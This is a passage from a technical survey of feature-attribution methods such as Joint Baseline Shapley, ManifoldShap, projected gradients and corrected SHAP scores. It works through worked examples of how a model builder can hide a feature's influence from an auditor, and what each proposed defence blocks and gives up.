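"Null player" has a different meaning here from its usual one, which is another name for the dummy axiom. Exactly one value function satisfies the whole list:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S}).$$

Joint Baseline Shapley is the Shapley value of this $v$, so it is Baseline Shapley applied to $f \cdot p$ instead of $f$.

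The proof first fixes the known features at their actual values in both $f$ and $p$, which leaves $v(S)$ unchanged by set relevance. The resulting functions don't depend on the known features, so their $v(S)$ equals $v(\varnothing)$ by the dummy axiom. By the null player axiom, $v(\varnothing)$ depends only on the values of $f$ and $p$ at $(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. Linearity makes $v$ a constant times the product of these two values, and completeness sets the constant to 1.

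Yeh and colleagues remark that this argument doesn't use the robustness axiom. But it relies on the assumption that doubling $p$ doubles $v$, and a doubled density is no longer a probability distribution. In the paper's appendix, they state linearity only for mixtures of distributions. Ordinary Baseline Shapley satisfies that weaker version, along with symmetry, dummy, null player and set relevance, so ruling it out then requires either robustness or the new form of completeness.

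In the running example, with baseline $(0,0)$ and explained input $(1,1)$, the two unrealistic inputs have probability zero:

$$v(\varnothing) = 0 \cdot \tfrac12, \qquad v(\{1\}) = a \cdot 0, \qquad v(\{2\}) = b \cdot 0, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = 1 \cdot \tfrac12.$$

The scores are $(1/4, 1/4)$ for any $a$ and $b$, so the builder can no longer move credit by changing those outputs. But feature 2 gets half the credit for the model $x_1$. The revised dummy axiom does not rule this out, because it covers only features that are irrelevant to both the model and the density, and $p$ depends on feature 2.

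The robustness axiom holds with $T = 1$, so no score moves by more than $2\varepsilon$. This limit is less reassuring for unusual people, whose scores are already tiny. In the earlier example, one person in 1,000 has $x_1 = 1$, and $x_2$ is an independent coin flip. For the model $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, someone at $(1,1)$ has scores of $(0.00025, 0.00025)$. If the builder changes the output at $(1,0)$ from 0 to 1, the scores become $(0.0005, 0)$. Each score moves by only 0.00025, but feature 2's share of the credit drops from half to zero.

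### What the density does to the scores

Joint Baseline Shapley and conditional attribution both give $(1/4, 1/4)$ in the running example, but this is a coincidence. If $(1,1)$ makes up 90% of the records and $(0,0)$ the other 10%, conditional attribution gives each feature 0.05, because an output of 1 is close to the average output. Joint Baseline Shapley gives each feature 0.45, because $(1,1)$ is common.

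With the same data, a model that outputs 1 for everyone gets $(0.4, 0.4)$, although neither feature affects its output. The scores also depend on which outcome the auditor explains. If $h$ is the probability of approval, its scores at $(1,1)$ are $(0.45, 0.45)$. The probability of refusal is $1 - h$, so its scores should be the same with the signs reversed, but they are $(-0.05, -0.05)$.

The only feature a model uses can even score zero. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, give an example with two independent standard normal features and the model $f = e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density $p$ is proportional to $e^{-x_1^2/2}\,e^{-x_2^2/2}$, so $x_1$ cancels out of $f \cdot p$. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, the output rises from 1 to 7.4, but $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores about $-0.06$. The paper presents the example for a version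 of the method that averages over many baselines, but the same cancellation occurs with a single baseline.

For continuous features, a density also has units. Converting income from dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies the density, and therefore every score, by 1,000, so the ranking and the shares of credit stay the same. Yeh and colleagues accept this and rescale the density to lie between 0 and 1. The size of a score then has no meaning by itself, and the auditor cannot check the total against the change in the model's output.

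A curved change of scale does more damage. Let two independent features be spread evenly between 0 and 10, so that the density is 0.01 everywhere, and explain the model $x_1$ at $(2,2)$ with baseline $(1,1)$. The scores are $(0.01, 0)$. If the builder stores the logarithm of feature 2 instead, the density becomes $0.01\,x_2$, and

$$v(\varnothing) = 0.01, \qquad v(\{1\}) = 0.02, \qquad v(\{2\}) = 0.02, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = 0.04.$$

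Both features now score 0.015. The inert feature gets half the credit only because the storage format changed, since the people and the predictions are the same as before. An auditor who uses this method therefore needs to fix the scale of every feature before estimating the density.

### The census experiment

In early 2022, Yeh and colleagues tested their method on census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000 and built in a bias related to sex. They then fine-tuned it so that sex had the opposite effect on its outputs wherever the estimated density was low. The original and fine-tuned networks made the same prediction for at least 98% of the data. Where they disagreed, their predicted probabilities differed by only 0.07 on average.

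| Method | Average score for sex after tampering |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline Shapley and marginal attribution | Became negative |
| Conditional attribution, estimated by sampling or with a surrogate | Fell by more than half |
| Joint Baseline Shapley, with one baseline or many | Fell slightly |

Yeh and colleagues obtained the surrogate result by tampering with the surrogate itself, as described earlier. Estimation error may partly explain the poor result for sampling, because the estimated density never reached zero, so unrealistic inputs kept some weight.

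The experiment also favored Joint Baseline Shapley. Yeh and colleagues altered the network only where their own rescaled density estimate was below 0.1, and they weighted the scores by the density from the same procedure, so the method was bound to give the altered region little weight. A real builder would not have the auditor's density estimate, but could look for unlikely inputs that the estimate wrongly treats as likely.

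Yeh and colleagues estimated the density by training a classifier to tell real records from ones with some features set to the baseline. If the classifier gives a record probability $r$ of being real, the density is proportional to $r/(1-r)$. They kept $r$ between 0.01 and 0.99, so the lowest possible density is about 1/9,800 of the highest. This minimum hardly matters for a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, but if the outputs have no limit, the builder can offset the low density with an output of 9,800.

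A second experiment supports the view that Joint Baseline Shapley explains $f \cdot p$ more than $f$. Yeh and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels from 50 photographs and measured how quickly $f \cdot p$ and the model's output $f$ fell. A smaller area under the curve means a faster fall. Joint Baseline Shapley did best for $f \cdot p$, with an area of 0.21 against 0.27 for Baseline Shapley. Baseline Shapley did better for $f$ alone, with 0.50 against 0.55.

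### ManifoldShap

ManifoldShap, the method that Taufiq and colleagues propose, explains $f$ itself. It starts from the marginal rule and discards every draw that falls outside a chosen region $Z$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S,\, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\big].$$

The general definition sets the known features by intervention, so it can also account for causal links between features. The formula above applies when setting one model input leaves the others unchanged, as Janzing and colleagues argue it does. The region can contain all inputs whose density exceeds a threshold, or it can be the smallest one that holds, say, 99.9% of the data. A classifier trained to recognize artificial records can also define the region.

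The new axiom here is a form of robustness on $Z$:

$$|v_f(S) - v_g(S)| \le \sup_{z \in Z} |f(z) - g(z)|.$$

The right-hand side is the largest difference between the two models inside the region. Two models that agree on $Z$ therefore get the same scores, however much they differ elsewhere. If $Z$ leaves out some rare but real records, this requirement is stricter than strong implementation invariance, because it also covers models that differ on those records. Taufiq and colleagues prove that Joint Baseline Shapley and conditional attribution both lack this protection when $Z$ leaves out a positive share of the data.

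Under a slightly modified completeness axiom, the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output inside $Z$. The dummy axiom now also requires that the range of values $Z$ allows for each feature does not depend on the other features. Redundant features violate this condition. In the running example, a natural choice for $Z$ is the two real records. Once feature 1 is known to be 1, the method discards $(1,0)$ and keeps $(1,1)$, so $v(\{1\}) = 1$. Likewise, $v(\{2\}) = 1$, and with $v(\varnothing) = 1/2$ the scores are $(1/4, 1/4)$ for every $a$ and $b$. When features are exact copies, ManifoldShap is the same as conditional attribution.

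Taufiq and colleagues defend the extra condition by considering a second model that equals $f$ inside $Z$ and 0 outside. This model depends on feature 2, because feature 2 helps determine whether an input is in $Z$. They argue that a score of zero for feature 2 would be misleading, since nobody can tell the two models apart inside $Z$. This is a good argument if only the model's behavior on $Z$ matters, but it is less convincing to an auditor who has the submitted model and can check that it ignores feature 2.

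### Closeness to the causal effect

Taufiq and colleagues claim that ManifoldShap's advantage over conditional attribution is causal accuracy. They consider every value function that averages the model's outputs over some distribution of inputs and is robust on $Z$. They prove that no such distribution is closer than ManifoldShap's to the one that intervention would produce. They measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

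Even the closest distribution that a robust rule can use may be far from the interventional one. For the coalition $\{1\}$ in the running example, intervention produces $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ equally often. A robust rule cannot use $(1,0)$, so its distance from the interventional distribution is at least 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. ManifoldShap achieves this minimum by using only $(1,1)$, but so does the conditional rule.

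The advantage appears when features are correlated but not identical. In one test, Taufiq and colleagues scored 500 records using two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model whose output was feature 1. Feature 2 outranked feature 1 for more than 30% of the records under conditional attribution, about 20% under Joint Baseline Shapley averaged over baselines, 4% under ManifoldShap and none under marginal attribution.

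They then altered the model outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. Marginal attribution now ranked feature 2 first for over half the records, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%. The ManifoldShap figure would have stayed at 4% if $Z$ had excluded every altered input, so $Z$ probably included some.

They also built classifiers that used only race on realistic inputs from two datasets, one about criminal defendants and one about crime in US communities. On other inputs, the classifiers used two artificial columns that correlated with race. Every rival method in the comparison ranked an artificial column first for more records than it ranked race first. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most records and never ranked an artificial column first. As in the census experiment, the test favored the new method, because the classifiers changed their behavior outside the same region that ManifoldShap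 used.

### Rare inputs inside the region

The choice of $Z$ matters because ManifoldShap can exaggerate the effect of rare inputs in $Z$. In an earlier version of the running example, $(1,0)$ occurs once in a thousand records. Suppose $Z$ contains all three inputs that occur, and the builder changes the output of the model $x_1$ at $(1,0)$ from 1 to 0. The conditional scores at $(1,1)$ barely change from $(0.25, 0.25)$, but the ManifoldShap scores change to $(0, 0.501)$, so feature 1 loses all its credit.

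This happens because ManifoldShap keeps the marginal rule's weights for inputs inside $Z$. When feature 1 is known to be 1, about half the draws for feature 2 are 0, so $(1,0)$ gets about half the weight despite being rare.

The auditor can prevent this attack by leaving $(1,0)$ out of $Z$. But ManifoldShap requires the explained input to be in $Z$, so she then cannot explain the model's output for people at $(1,0)$. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the model inside $Z$ can have a large effect on the scores. They also note that a larger $Z$ brings the scores closer to marginal attribution but gives less protection.

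The share of draws that ManifoldShap discards determines how much this trade-off matters. Let $Q_S$ be the share of marginal draws for coalition $S$ that land in $Z$. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the marginal and ManifoldShap values of $v(S)$ differ by at most $1 - Q_S$. So if ManifoldShap discards at most 2% of the draws for every coalition, each of its scores is within 0.04 of the marginal score, and a globally inert feature scores within 0.04 of zero. Under the same condition, a builder's changes outside $Z$ can move a marginal score by at most 0.04. An auditor can use either method in this case, but if ManifoldShap discards half the draws, she has to decide which guarantee she needs.

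### Projected gradients

For methods based on derivatives, the builder's freedom lies in directions that point away from the data. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, propose removing that part of the gradient. At a point $x$ on the data surface, let $q_1, \dots, q_m$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions in which the data vary. The projected gradient is

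$$P\,\nabla f(x), \qquad P = \sum_{k=1}^m q_k\, q_k^{\top}.$$

If two differentiable models agree everywhere on the data surface, they change at the same rate in every direction along it, so their projected gradients are identical. The projected gradient therefore satisfies a form of strong implementation invariance.

In the earlier example where the data fill the diagonal of a square, the model $x_1 + c\,(x_2 - x_1)$ has gradient $(1-c,\ c)$. The only data direction is $q = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, so

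$$P\begin{pmatrix}1-c\\ c\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1-c\\ c\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1/2\\1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If we use the projected gradient in Integrated Gradients, the scores from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ change from $(1-c,\ c)$ to $(1/2, 1/2)$, so they no longer depend on the builder's choice of $c$. But when $c = 0$, the model is $x_1$, and feature 2 still gets half the credit even though it is globally inert.

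Completeness still holds as long as the path stays on the data surface. Movement along such a path always follows the surface, so the part of the gradient that the projection removes adds nothing to the total. A straight line between two points on a curved surface leaves the surface, and off the surface the method has no data directions to project onto.

The projection also introduces a dependence on units, which Integrated Gradients does not have. Suppose the builder stores feature 2 in units that make its values ten times as large. The data direction becomes $(1,10)/\sqrt{101}$, and the scores from $(0,0)$ to $(1,10)$ are

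$$\left(\frac{1}{101},\ \frac{100}{101}\right)$$

for every $c$. In the model $x_1$, the only feature that does anything now gets 1% of the credit. This manipulation is easier than designing a special model. The auditor should therefore put all features on a common scale herself, though any such scale involves a choice.

She also has to estimate the data directions. Anders and colleagues fit a flat surface through a record's nearest neighbors, which requires many similar records. For a set of small color photographs, they instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and derived the directions from how its reconstructions changed. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

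Small errors in the directions can matter because limits on a model's outputs do not limit its gradient. If the estimated direction in the diagonal example is wrong by one degree, the builder can make both scores almost zero by choosing $c \approx -28$. The scores would then no longer add up to the change in output, so the auditor should check completeness even after projecting.

### Whether a learned path helps

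The most recent of these proposals keeps the model's own derivatives and changes the path. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) separates the choice of path from the division of credit along it. For a fixed smooth path $\gamma$, define the trace of feature $i$ as the rate at which it contributes to the output:

$$r_i(t) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t).$$

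The paper's fixed-path axioms include completeness and linearity, and they require that traveling the path at a different speed leave the scores unchanged. They also include a dummy axiom for the path, under which a feature whose trace is always zero scores zero. The additional axiom is that a feature's score depends only on its own trace, and changes continuously with it. Given one technical condition, the only rule that satisfies them all is the usual path integral:

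$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 r_i(t)\,dt.$$

The technical condition is that for any feature $i$ with trace $r_i$, some other model has the same trace for that feature and zero traces for the rest. In that model, the other features score zero by the dummy axiom, so by completeness feature $i$'s score is the whole change in output, which is the integral of $r_i$. Since the score depends only on the trace, feature $i$ must get the same score in the original model. The condition can fail if the path crosses itself, because the model has only one gradient at the crossing point.

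The theorem shows that the axioms rule out any other formula for the same path, but it does not protect the auditor from the builder. On the diagonal, the traces are $1-c$ and $c$, so the axioms require the scores $(1-c,\ c)$. They also rule out projected gradients, whose score for feature 1 depends on the derivative with respect to feature 2. Requiring each score to depend only on its own trace therefore leaves the builder the freedom that the projection removes.

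*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* chooses the path using a generative model that gradually turns samples from a simple distribution, such as random noise, into realistic data. The ideal transformation has the lowest average squared speed. The method runs the learned transformation backward from the explained input to find a starting point, and adds up the derivatives of the builder's model along the way. The builder's model does not affect the path, which is an advantage over methods that adapt the path to the model's gradients.

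In the ideal case the path is a straight line, so the result is Integrated Gradients with a baseline matched to the input. The paper does not claim that the points on the path are realistic. If the path starts from noise, the builder also controls the output at the starting point. Even realistic points would not be enough, as the diagonal example showed.

The paper's experiments address different questions. Retraining the generative model to produce straighter paths made the attributions more consistent between training runs, raising the average rank correlation from 0.66 to 0.88. When a learned path and a straight line had the same endpoints, neither was consistently better at identifying the pixels that mattered to the model. The choice of starting point may therefore matter more than the shape of the path, but neither choice limits what a builder can do to the derivatives.

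### What each proposal blocks and gives up

The last column gives the scores for the model $x_1$, in the running example for the Shapley methods and on the diagonal for the gradient methods.

| Proposal | What it blocks | What it gives up or leaves open | Scores for $x_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Baseline Shapley | Changes on impossible inputs, and most of the effect of bounded changes on rare ones | The dummy axiom and completeness for $f$; scores depend on how features are stored and which class the auditor explains | (1/4, 1/4) |
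| ManifoldShap | All changes outside the region $Z$ | The dummy axiom when features are redundant; explanations for inputs outside $Z$; protection against changes at rare inputs inside it | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Projected gradients | Changes to derivatives in directions away from the data | The dummy axiom; scores depend on the units of each feature | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Learned transport path | The model's influence on the choice of path | Strong implementation invariance; the builder still controls derivatives away from the data | (1, 0) |

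## Reading a zero or a small score

The dummy axiom does not justify ruling out features that score zero. It guarantees a zero for any feature the model ignores, but a feature the model uses can also score zero.

One feature is enough to show why. The model $f(x) = 4x(1-x)$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1/2$, then falls back to 0 at $x=1$. With baseline 0 and explained input 1, Integrated Gradients gives

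$$\int_0^1 (4 - 8t)\,dt = 0.$$

The first half of the path contributes 1 and the second half contributes −1, so the attribution is zero. Any other method that satisfies completeness would also give zero, because the only feature must receive the whole difference $f(1) - f(0)$, which is zero.

Using many baselines only moves the zero scores to other inputs. If the baselines are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average output is 2/3 and the score at $x=1$ becomes −2/3. But the score is zero near $x = 0.21$ and $x = 0.79$, where the output equals the average, even though the output is changing quickly at both points.

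An auditor can catch many of these cases by looking at the individual terms before they are summed. For Integrated Gradients, adding the absolute values of the gradient along the path gives 2 instead of 0. For marginal attribution, each contribution compares pairs of queries that differ only in the feature being scored. If any pair has different outputs, the feature is not globally inert, even if its final score is zero. The auditor needs varied baselines, because the single baseline 0 gives only the pair $f(0)$ and $f(1)$.

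### Features that score zero on every record

A zero on one record may be a coincidence, so researchers often average a feature's absolute scores over the whole dataset. Bernard and colleagues, for example, used this average to select 20 of 48 medical measurements. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a feature can score zero on every real record and still matter to the model's predictions on those records.

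In their main example, the data lie on a ring. Shapley values are linear in the model's outputs, so a linear program can search for outputs that make every real score zero while keeping two real predictions far apart. The same thing happens on a three-by-three grid that is small enough to check by hand. The four inputs without parentheses are equally likely, and the five in parentheses never occur:

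| | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_1 = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_2 = 0$ | (1) | 1/2 | (0) |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1/3 | (1/2) | 2/3 |
| $x_2 = 2$ | (1) | 1/2 | (0) |

On real records, the output is always $1/3 + x_1/6$, so feature 1 alone determines it. At the record $(2,1)$, the marginal rule gives $v(\varnothing) = 1/2$, $v(\{1\}) = 1/3$, $v(\{2\}) = 1/2$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 2/3$. The scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big(\tfrac13 - \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12\big(\tfrac23 - \tfrac12\big) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12\big(\tfrac23 - \tfrac13\big) = \tfrac16.$$

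Feature 1 also scores zero on the other three records. The builder has hidden the only feature that matters on real data by choosing outputs for inputs that never occur. All the outputs are valid probabilities, so bounding them would not have prevented this.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose scoring artificial records too. They draw each feature independently from its own column of the data, which gives the extended distribution. The extended support is the set of inputs this can produce, and in the grid example it contains all nine cells. They prove that a feature's marginal scores are zero throughout the extended support exactly when the model does not depend on that feature there. Feature 1 scores 1/3 or −1/3 at the four corners, so the model does depend on it.

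A second theorem covers scores that are small but not zero. Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and feature $i$'s absolute score averages at most $\varepsilon$ when both the explained inputs and the reference records come from the extended distribution. Then some model $g$ that does not use feature $i$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}^*\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] \le d^2\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathbb{E}^*$ is the average over the extended distribution. With ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the mean squared error is at most 0.01, so the typical error is at most 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the bound is 1, which is useless, because always predicting 1/2 already keeps the squared error below 0.25.

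Averaging squared scores gives a much better guarantee. A step in the proof shows that

$$\mathbb{E}^*\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] \le d^2\;\mathbb{E}^*\big[\phi_i^2\big].$$

If ten features have scores with a root-mean-square of 0.001, dropping one of them causes a typical error of at most 0.01. The bound based on absolute scores would allow an error of up to 0.32.

The factor $d^2$ comes from interactions. When features are independent, a model splits into uncorrelated parts, each involving a particular group of features, and the Shapley value divides each part equally within its group. A part that involves all $d$ features therefore adds only $1/d$ of its size to each score. For example, if a model outputs 1 when an even number of ten coins land heads and 0 otherwise, each coin scores only 0.05 or −0.05, although flipping any coin always changes the output. The bound based on squared scores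 is exact for this model.

The method is easy to apply, since it only requires shuffling each column of the data separately and then computing the scores on the shuffled table. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for the difference between its results and the values it would approach with unlimited data. The bound holds even if Kernel SHAP approximates the Shapley values poorly.

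However, "safe to discard" means safe on average over shuffled records, which may not resemble real ones. Suppose a dataset has ten identical binary columns, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and one independent coin flip $z$. The model outputs $z$ if the ten columns agree and 0 otherwise. On real records the columns always agree, so the output is $z$. After shuffling, they agree in only one of every 512 records on average, and the average absolute score of $z$ is at most 0.001. The theorem then bounds the squared error of discarding $z$ at about 0.12 on shuffled records, but on real records any model without $z$ has a squared error of at least 0.25.

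If no real record is more than $K$ times as likely in the data as after shuffling, multiplying the bound by $K$ makes it valid for real records. Here $K$ is 512, so the bound becomes useless. Ordinary marginal scores on the unshuffled data would have exposed the trick, because they give $z$ about 0.3 or −0.3. An auditor should compute both averages before discarding anything. Passing both tests is a proof for real records only if the score on the extended support is exactly zero.

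### When scores do no better than guessing

People also use scores to infer what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Ruishan Liu and colleagues, for example, took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule for cancer trials had no effect on survival. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

Their theorem concerns a user who wants to tell apart two ways the output might respond to a feature near the explained input, such as rising or falling with income. She sees only the scores. For any method that is complete and linear, and any rule for turning scores into an answer,

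$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

where both are the probabilities of a correct answer for the worst model, as defined earlier. A coin that answers "yes" with probability $\tau$ has specificity $1-\tau$ and sensitivity $\tau$, so it already reaches this limit.

The theorem requires that the feature vary continuously around its actual value and that some of the baseline distribution lie outside the neighborhood. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to include models that behave in either way inside the neighborhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet this second condition. Linear models do not, and their scores do reveal how they behave.

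The proof uses models that depend on a single feature. Completeness then sets that feature's score to the prediction minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the model's slope outside the neighborhood can move this average to any value without affecting the behavior inside. Any local behavior is therefore compatible with any score. For example, with baseline 0, the feature scores zero at $x=1$ in both $4x(1-x)$ and $-4x(1-x)$, although the first is falling there and the second is rising. The feature also scores zero in a model that always outputs 0.

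The result follows from the axioms that the uniqueness theorems rely on. Bilodeau and colleagues use "linearity" to mean that, in a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. This property follows from the report's linearity, dummy and completeness axioms together. The result applies to every method that satisfies those three axioms, so choosing a different path or proving that one method is unique cannot avoid it. Completeness ties the score to a baseline that may be far from the explained input, but the user is asking about nearby inputs.

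The plain gradient can do better because it does not satisfy completeness and ignores the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues state that it detects local changes perfectly in a small enough neighborhood, and that one neighborhood size works for a whole class of models. This claim is too strong if the class contains arbitrarily sharp curves. The model $1000(x-1)^2$ has zero gradient at $x=1$, but its output reaches 0.1 at $x=1.01$. A model builder can therefore hide a feature from the gradient too.

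None of this weakens the dummy axiom: a nonzero score still proves that the model uses the feature somewhere.

Failures also occur in models that aren't contrived. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the models $ax^n - x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the score and the model's slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of the models. If $n=2$ and the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, this happens about 31% of the time.

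They also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks, then varied the features of 20 test examples one at a time to see how the output changed. They checked whether the scores could predict which direction of change would raise the output and which features had an unusually large effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other methods that use only the model's behavior near the explained input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

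These tests concern small changes, while SHAP compares a record with the whole dataset. The results were similar for changes ranging from 1% to 50% of a feature's range, so the size of the neighborhood does not fully explain them. The experiments do not show that the scores divide the difference from the baseline incorrectly.

### Querying the model directly

For a question about one record, the auditor can vary the feature herself. Suppose she wants to know whether raising it by up to $\delta$, with the others fixed, ever changes the output by $\varepsilon$ or more. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit, any such change leaves a trace over a stretch at least $\varepsilon/L$ wide. After $n$ random queries, she detects it with probability at least

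$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n,$$

and she never raises a false alarm about a feature with no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula with $2\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$, which holds if the largest change is far enough from the ends of the range.

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, 21 random queries give a 99% chance of detection, and five evenly spaced queries guarantee it. Querying takes less computation and is more reliable than an attribution, which would leave the question unanswered.

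The advantage shrinks when several features can change together. For ten features under similar conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries give a 90% chance of detection, and the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. That number also depends on $L$, which the builder controls. If $L$ is 1,000, the single-feature test needs about 23,000 random queries for the same 99% chance. Direct queries work best when the auditor can name the record, a few features and the range of changes that matters, and has some limit on how abruptly the output can change.

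### Credit for a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction

Researchers who define explanations by logic make a separate criticism. Since *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which built examples from Boolean functions, they have argued that even exact Shapley scores can mislead. They call scores misleading when a logically irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score or a relevant one gets zero.

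The classifier in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) outputs 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and $2x_2$ otherwise, which is the running example with $a=1$ and $b=2$. At $(1,1)$ the output is 1. Fixing $x_1=1$ guarantees that output, but fixing $x_2=1$ does not, because the output at $(0,1)$ is 2. Feature 1 is therefore relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

With baseline $(0,0)$, the value function is $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(\{1\})=1$, $v(\{2\})=2$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$, so

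$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-2) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(2-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 1.$$

The irrelevant feature gets all the credit. The marginal rule with the running example's data gives $(0, 1/2)$, which has the same fault.

This does not violate the dummy axiom, because changing $x_2$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 2 when $x_1 = 0$. Feature 2 has no effect when $x_1 = 1$, but the Shapley value also uses the model's outputs at $x_1 = 0$. Feature 1 scores zero because it raises the output by 1 when it becomes known first and lowers it by 1 when it becomes known second.

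The classifier is artificial in two ways. It treats class labels as numbers, and it relies on an input that never occurs in the running example. The fault does not depend on either. Suppose all four inputs are equally likely and the model outputs a probability of 0.1 at $(0,0)$, 0.9 at $(0,1)$ and 0.7 whenever $x_1=1$. This is a rescaled version of an example from Marques-Silva and colleagues. At $(1,1)$ the values are

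$$v(\varnothing)=0.6, \qquad v(\{1\})=0.7, \qquad v(\{2\})=0.8, \qquad v(\{1,2\})=0.7,$$

and the scores are $(0, 0.1)$. Feature 1 still fixes the prediction and gets no credit.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for any even number of features from four up, some Boolean function has both faults at the same input. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model with the same problem. We cannot tell from these examples how often ordinary training produces the problem, but an auditor has to consider models that a builder chose deliberately.

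Looking at more records would keep the auditor from discarding feature 1, because its absolute score averages 0.1 over all four inputs of the probability model. But she would still be misled about the prediction for the applicant at $(1,1)$ if she took the zero score there to mean that feature 1 did not matter.

### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function. A coalition is now worth 1 if fixing its features guarantees a prediction similar to the one being explained, and 0 otherwise:

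$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(z) \approx f(x) \text{ for every } z \text{ with } z_S = x_S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The corrected SHAP scores are the Shapley values of $v_a$. A feature's corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is logically irrelevant to the prediction.

The proof uses the fact that adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so $v_a$ never falls and no contributions can cancel. If feature $i$ belongs to a minimal sufficient set, removing it makes the set insufficient, so adding it back contributes 1 and its score is positive. Conversely, suppose that adding $i$ to some insufficient set $S$ makes it sufficient. Any minimal sufficient set within $S \cup \{i\}$ must contain $i$, because otherwise $S$ would already be sufficient.

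The corrected scores fix the misleading classifier, in the last row below, but do not stop the builder from moving credit through inputs that never occur:

| $a$ | $b$ | Marginal attribution at $(1,1)$ | Corrected SHAP scores at $(1,1)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | (1/2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1/2) | (0, 1) |
| 0 | 0 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 1 | 2 | (0, 1/2) | (1, 0) |

The first two rows are the models $x_1$ and $x_2$, which agree on all real records but have corrected scores as different as they could be. A feature that doesn't affect a model's output on any input still scores zero, so the dummy axiom holds.

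The main objection to corrected scores is that they measure something different. Marginal attribution divides the difference between a prediction and the average among the features, in the units of the model's output. Corrected scores measure how much each feature contributes to guaranteeing the prediction. They are never negative, and they add up to 1 whether the prediction is slightly above average or far below it. An applicant who wants to know which facts settled her case may prefer them, but she cannot learn from them how many points she lost for a late payment. Failing to identify logical relevance is a flaw in ordinary Shapley scores only if they were meant to identify it.

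Corrected scores, like logical irrelevance, depend on which predictions count as similar. In the probability model, the corrected scores at $(1,1)$ are $(1, 0)$ if the tolerance is below 0.2. At 0.2, the output of 0.9 counts as similar to 0.7, so fixing either feature is sufficient and the scores become $(1/2, 1/2)$. At 0.6, every output counts as similar, so both features score zero. The auditor should choose the tolerance before she sees the scores.

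Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, raise the further objection that this approach treats all insufficient sets alike, even if one comes much closer to guaranteeing the prediction. They give a three-feature classifier in which no single change alters the prediction being explained, but seven changes to a pair of features do. One changes features 1 and 2, four change features 1 and 3, and two change features 2 and 3. Each feature's corrected score is still 1/3, because fixing any two features is sufficient.

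Their alternative credits a coalition for each of the seven changes it blocks. The Shapley value then divides the credit for each change equally between the two features involved. As shares of the total, the scores are about 0.36, 0.21 and 0.43, so feature 3 scores highest. These scores are more informative, but they don't account for how likely each change is.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from SHAP on 11 datasets with those from nuSHAP, a tool that estimates corrected scores. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top features. When they ranked SHAP scores by sign as well as size, the average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, which seems inconsistent with the higher figures. Even low overlap would not show that SHAP was wrong,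 because the two tools measure different things.

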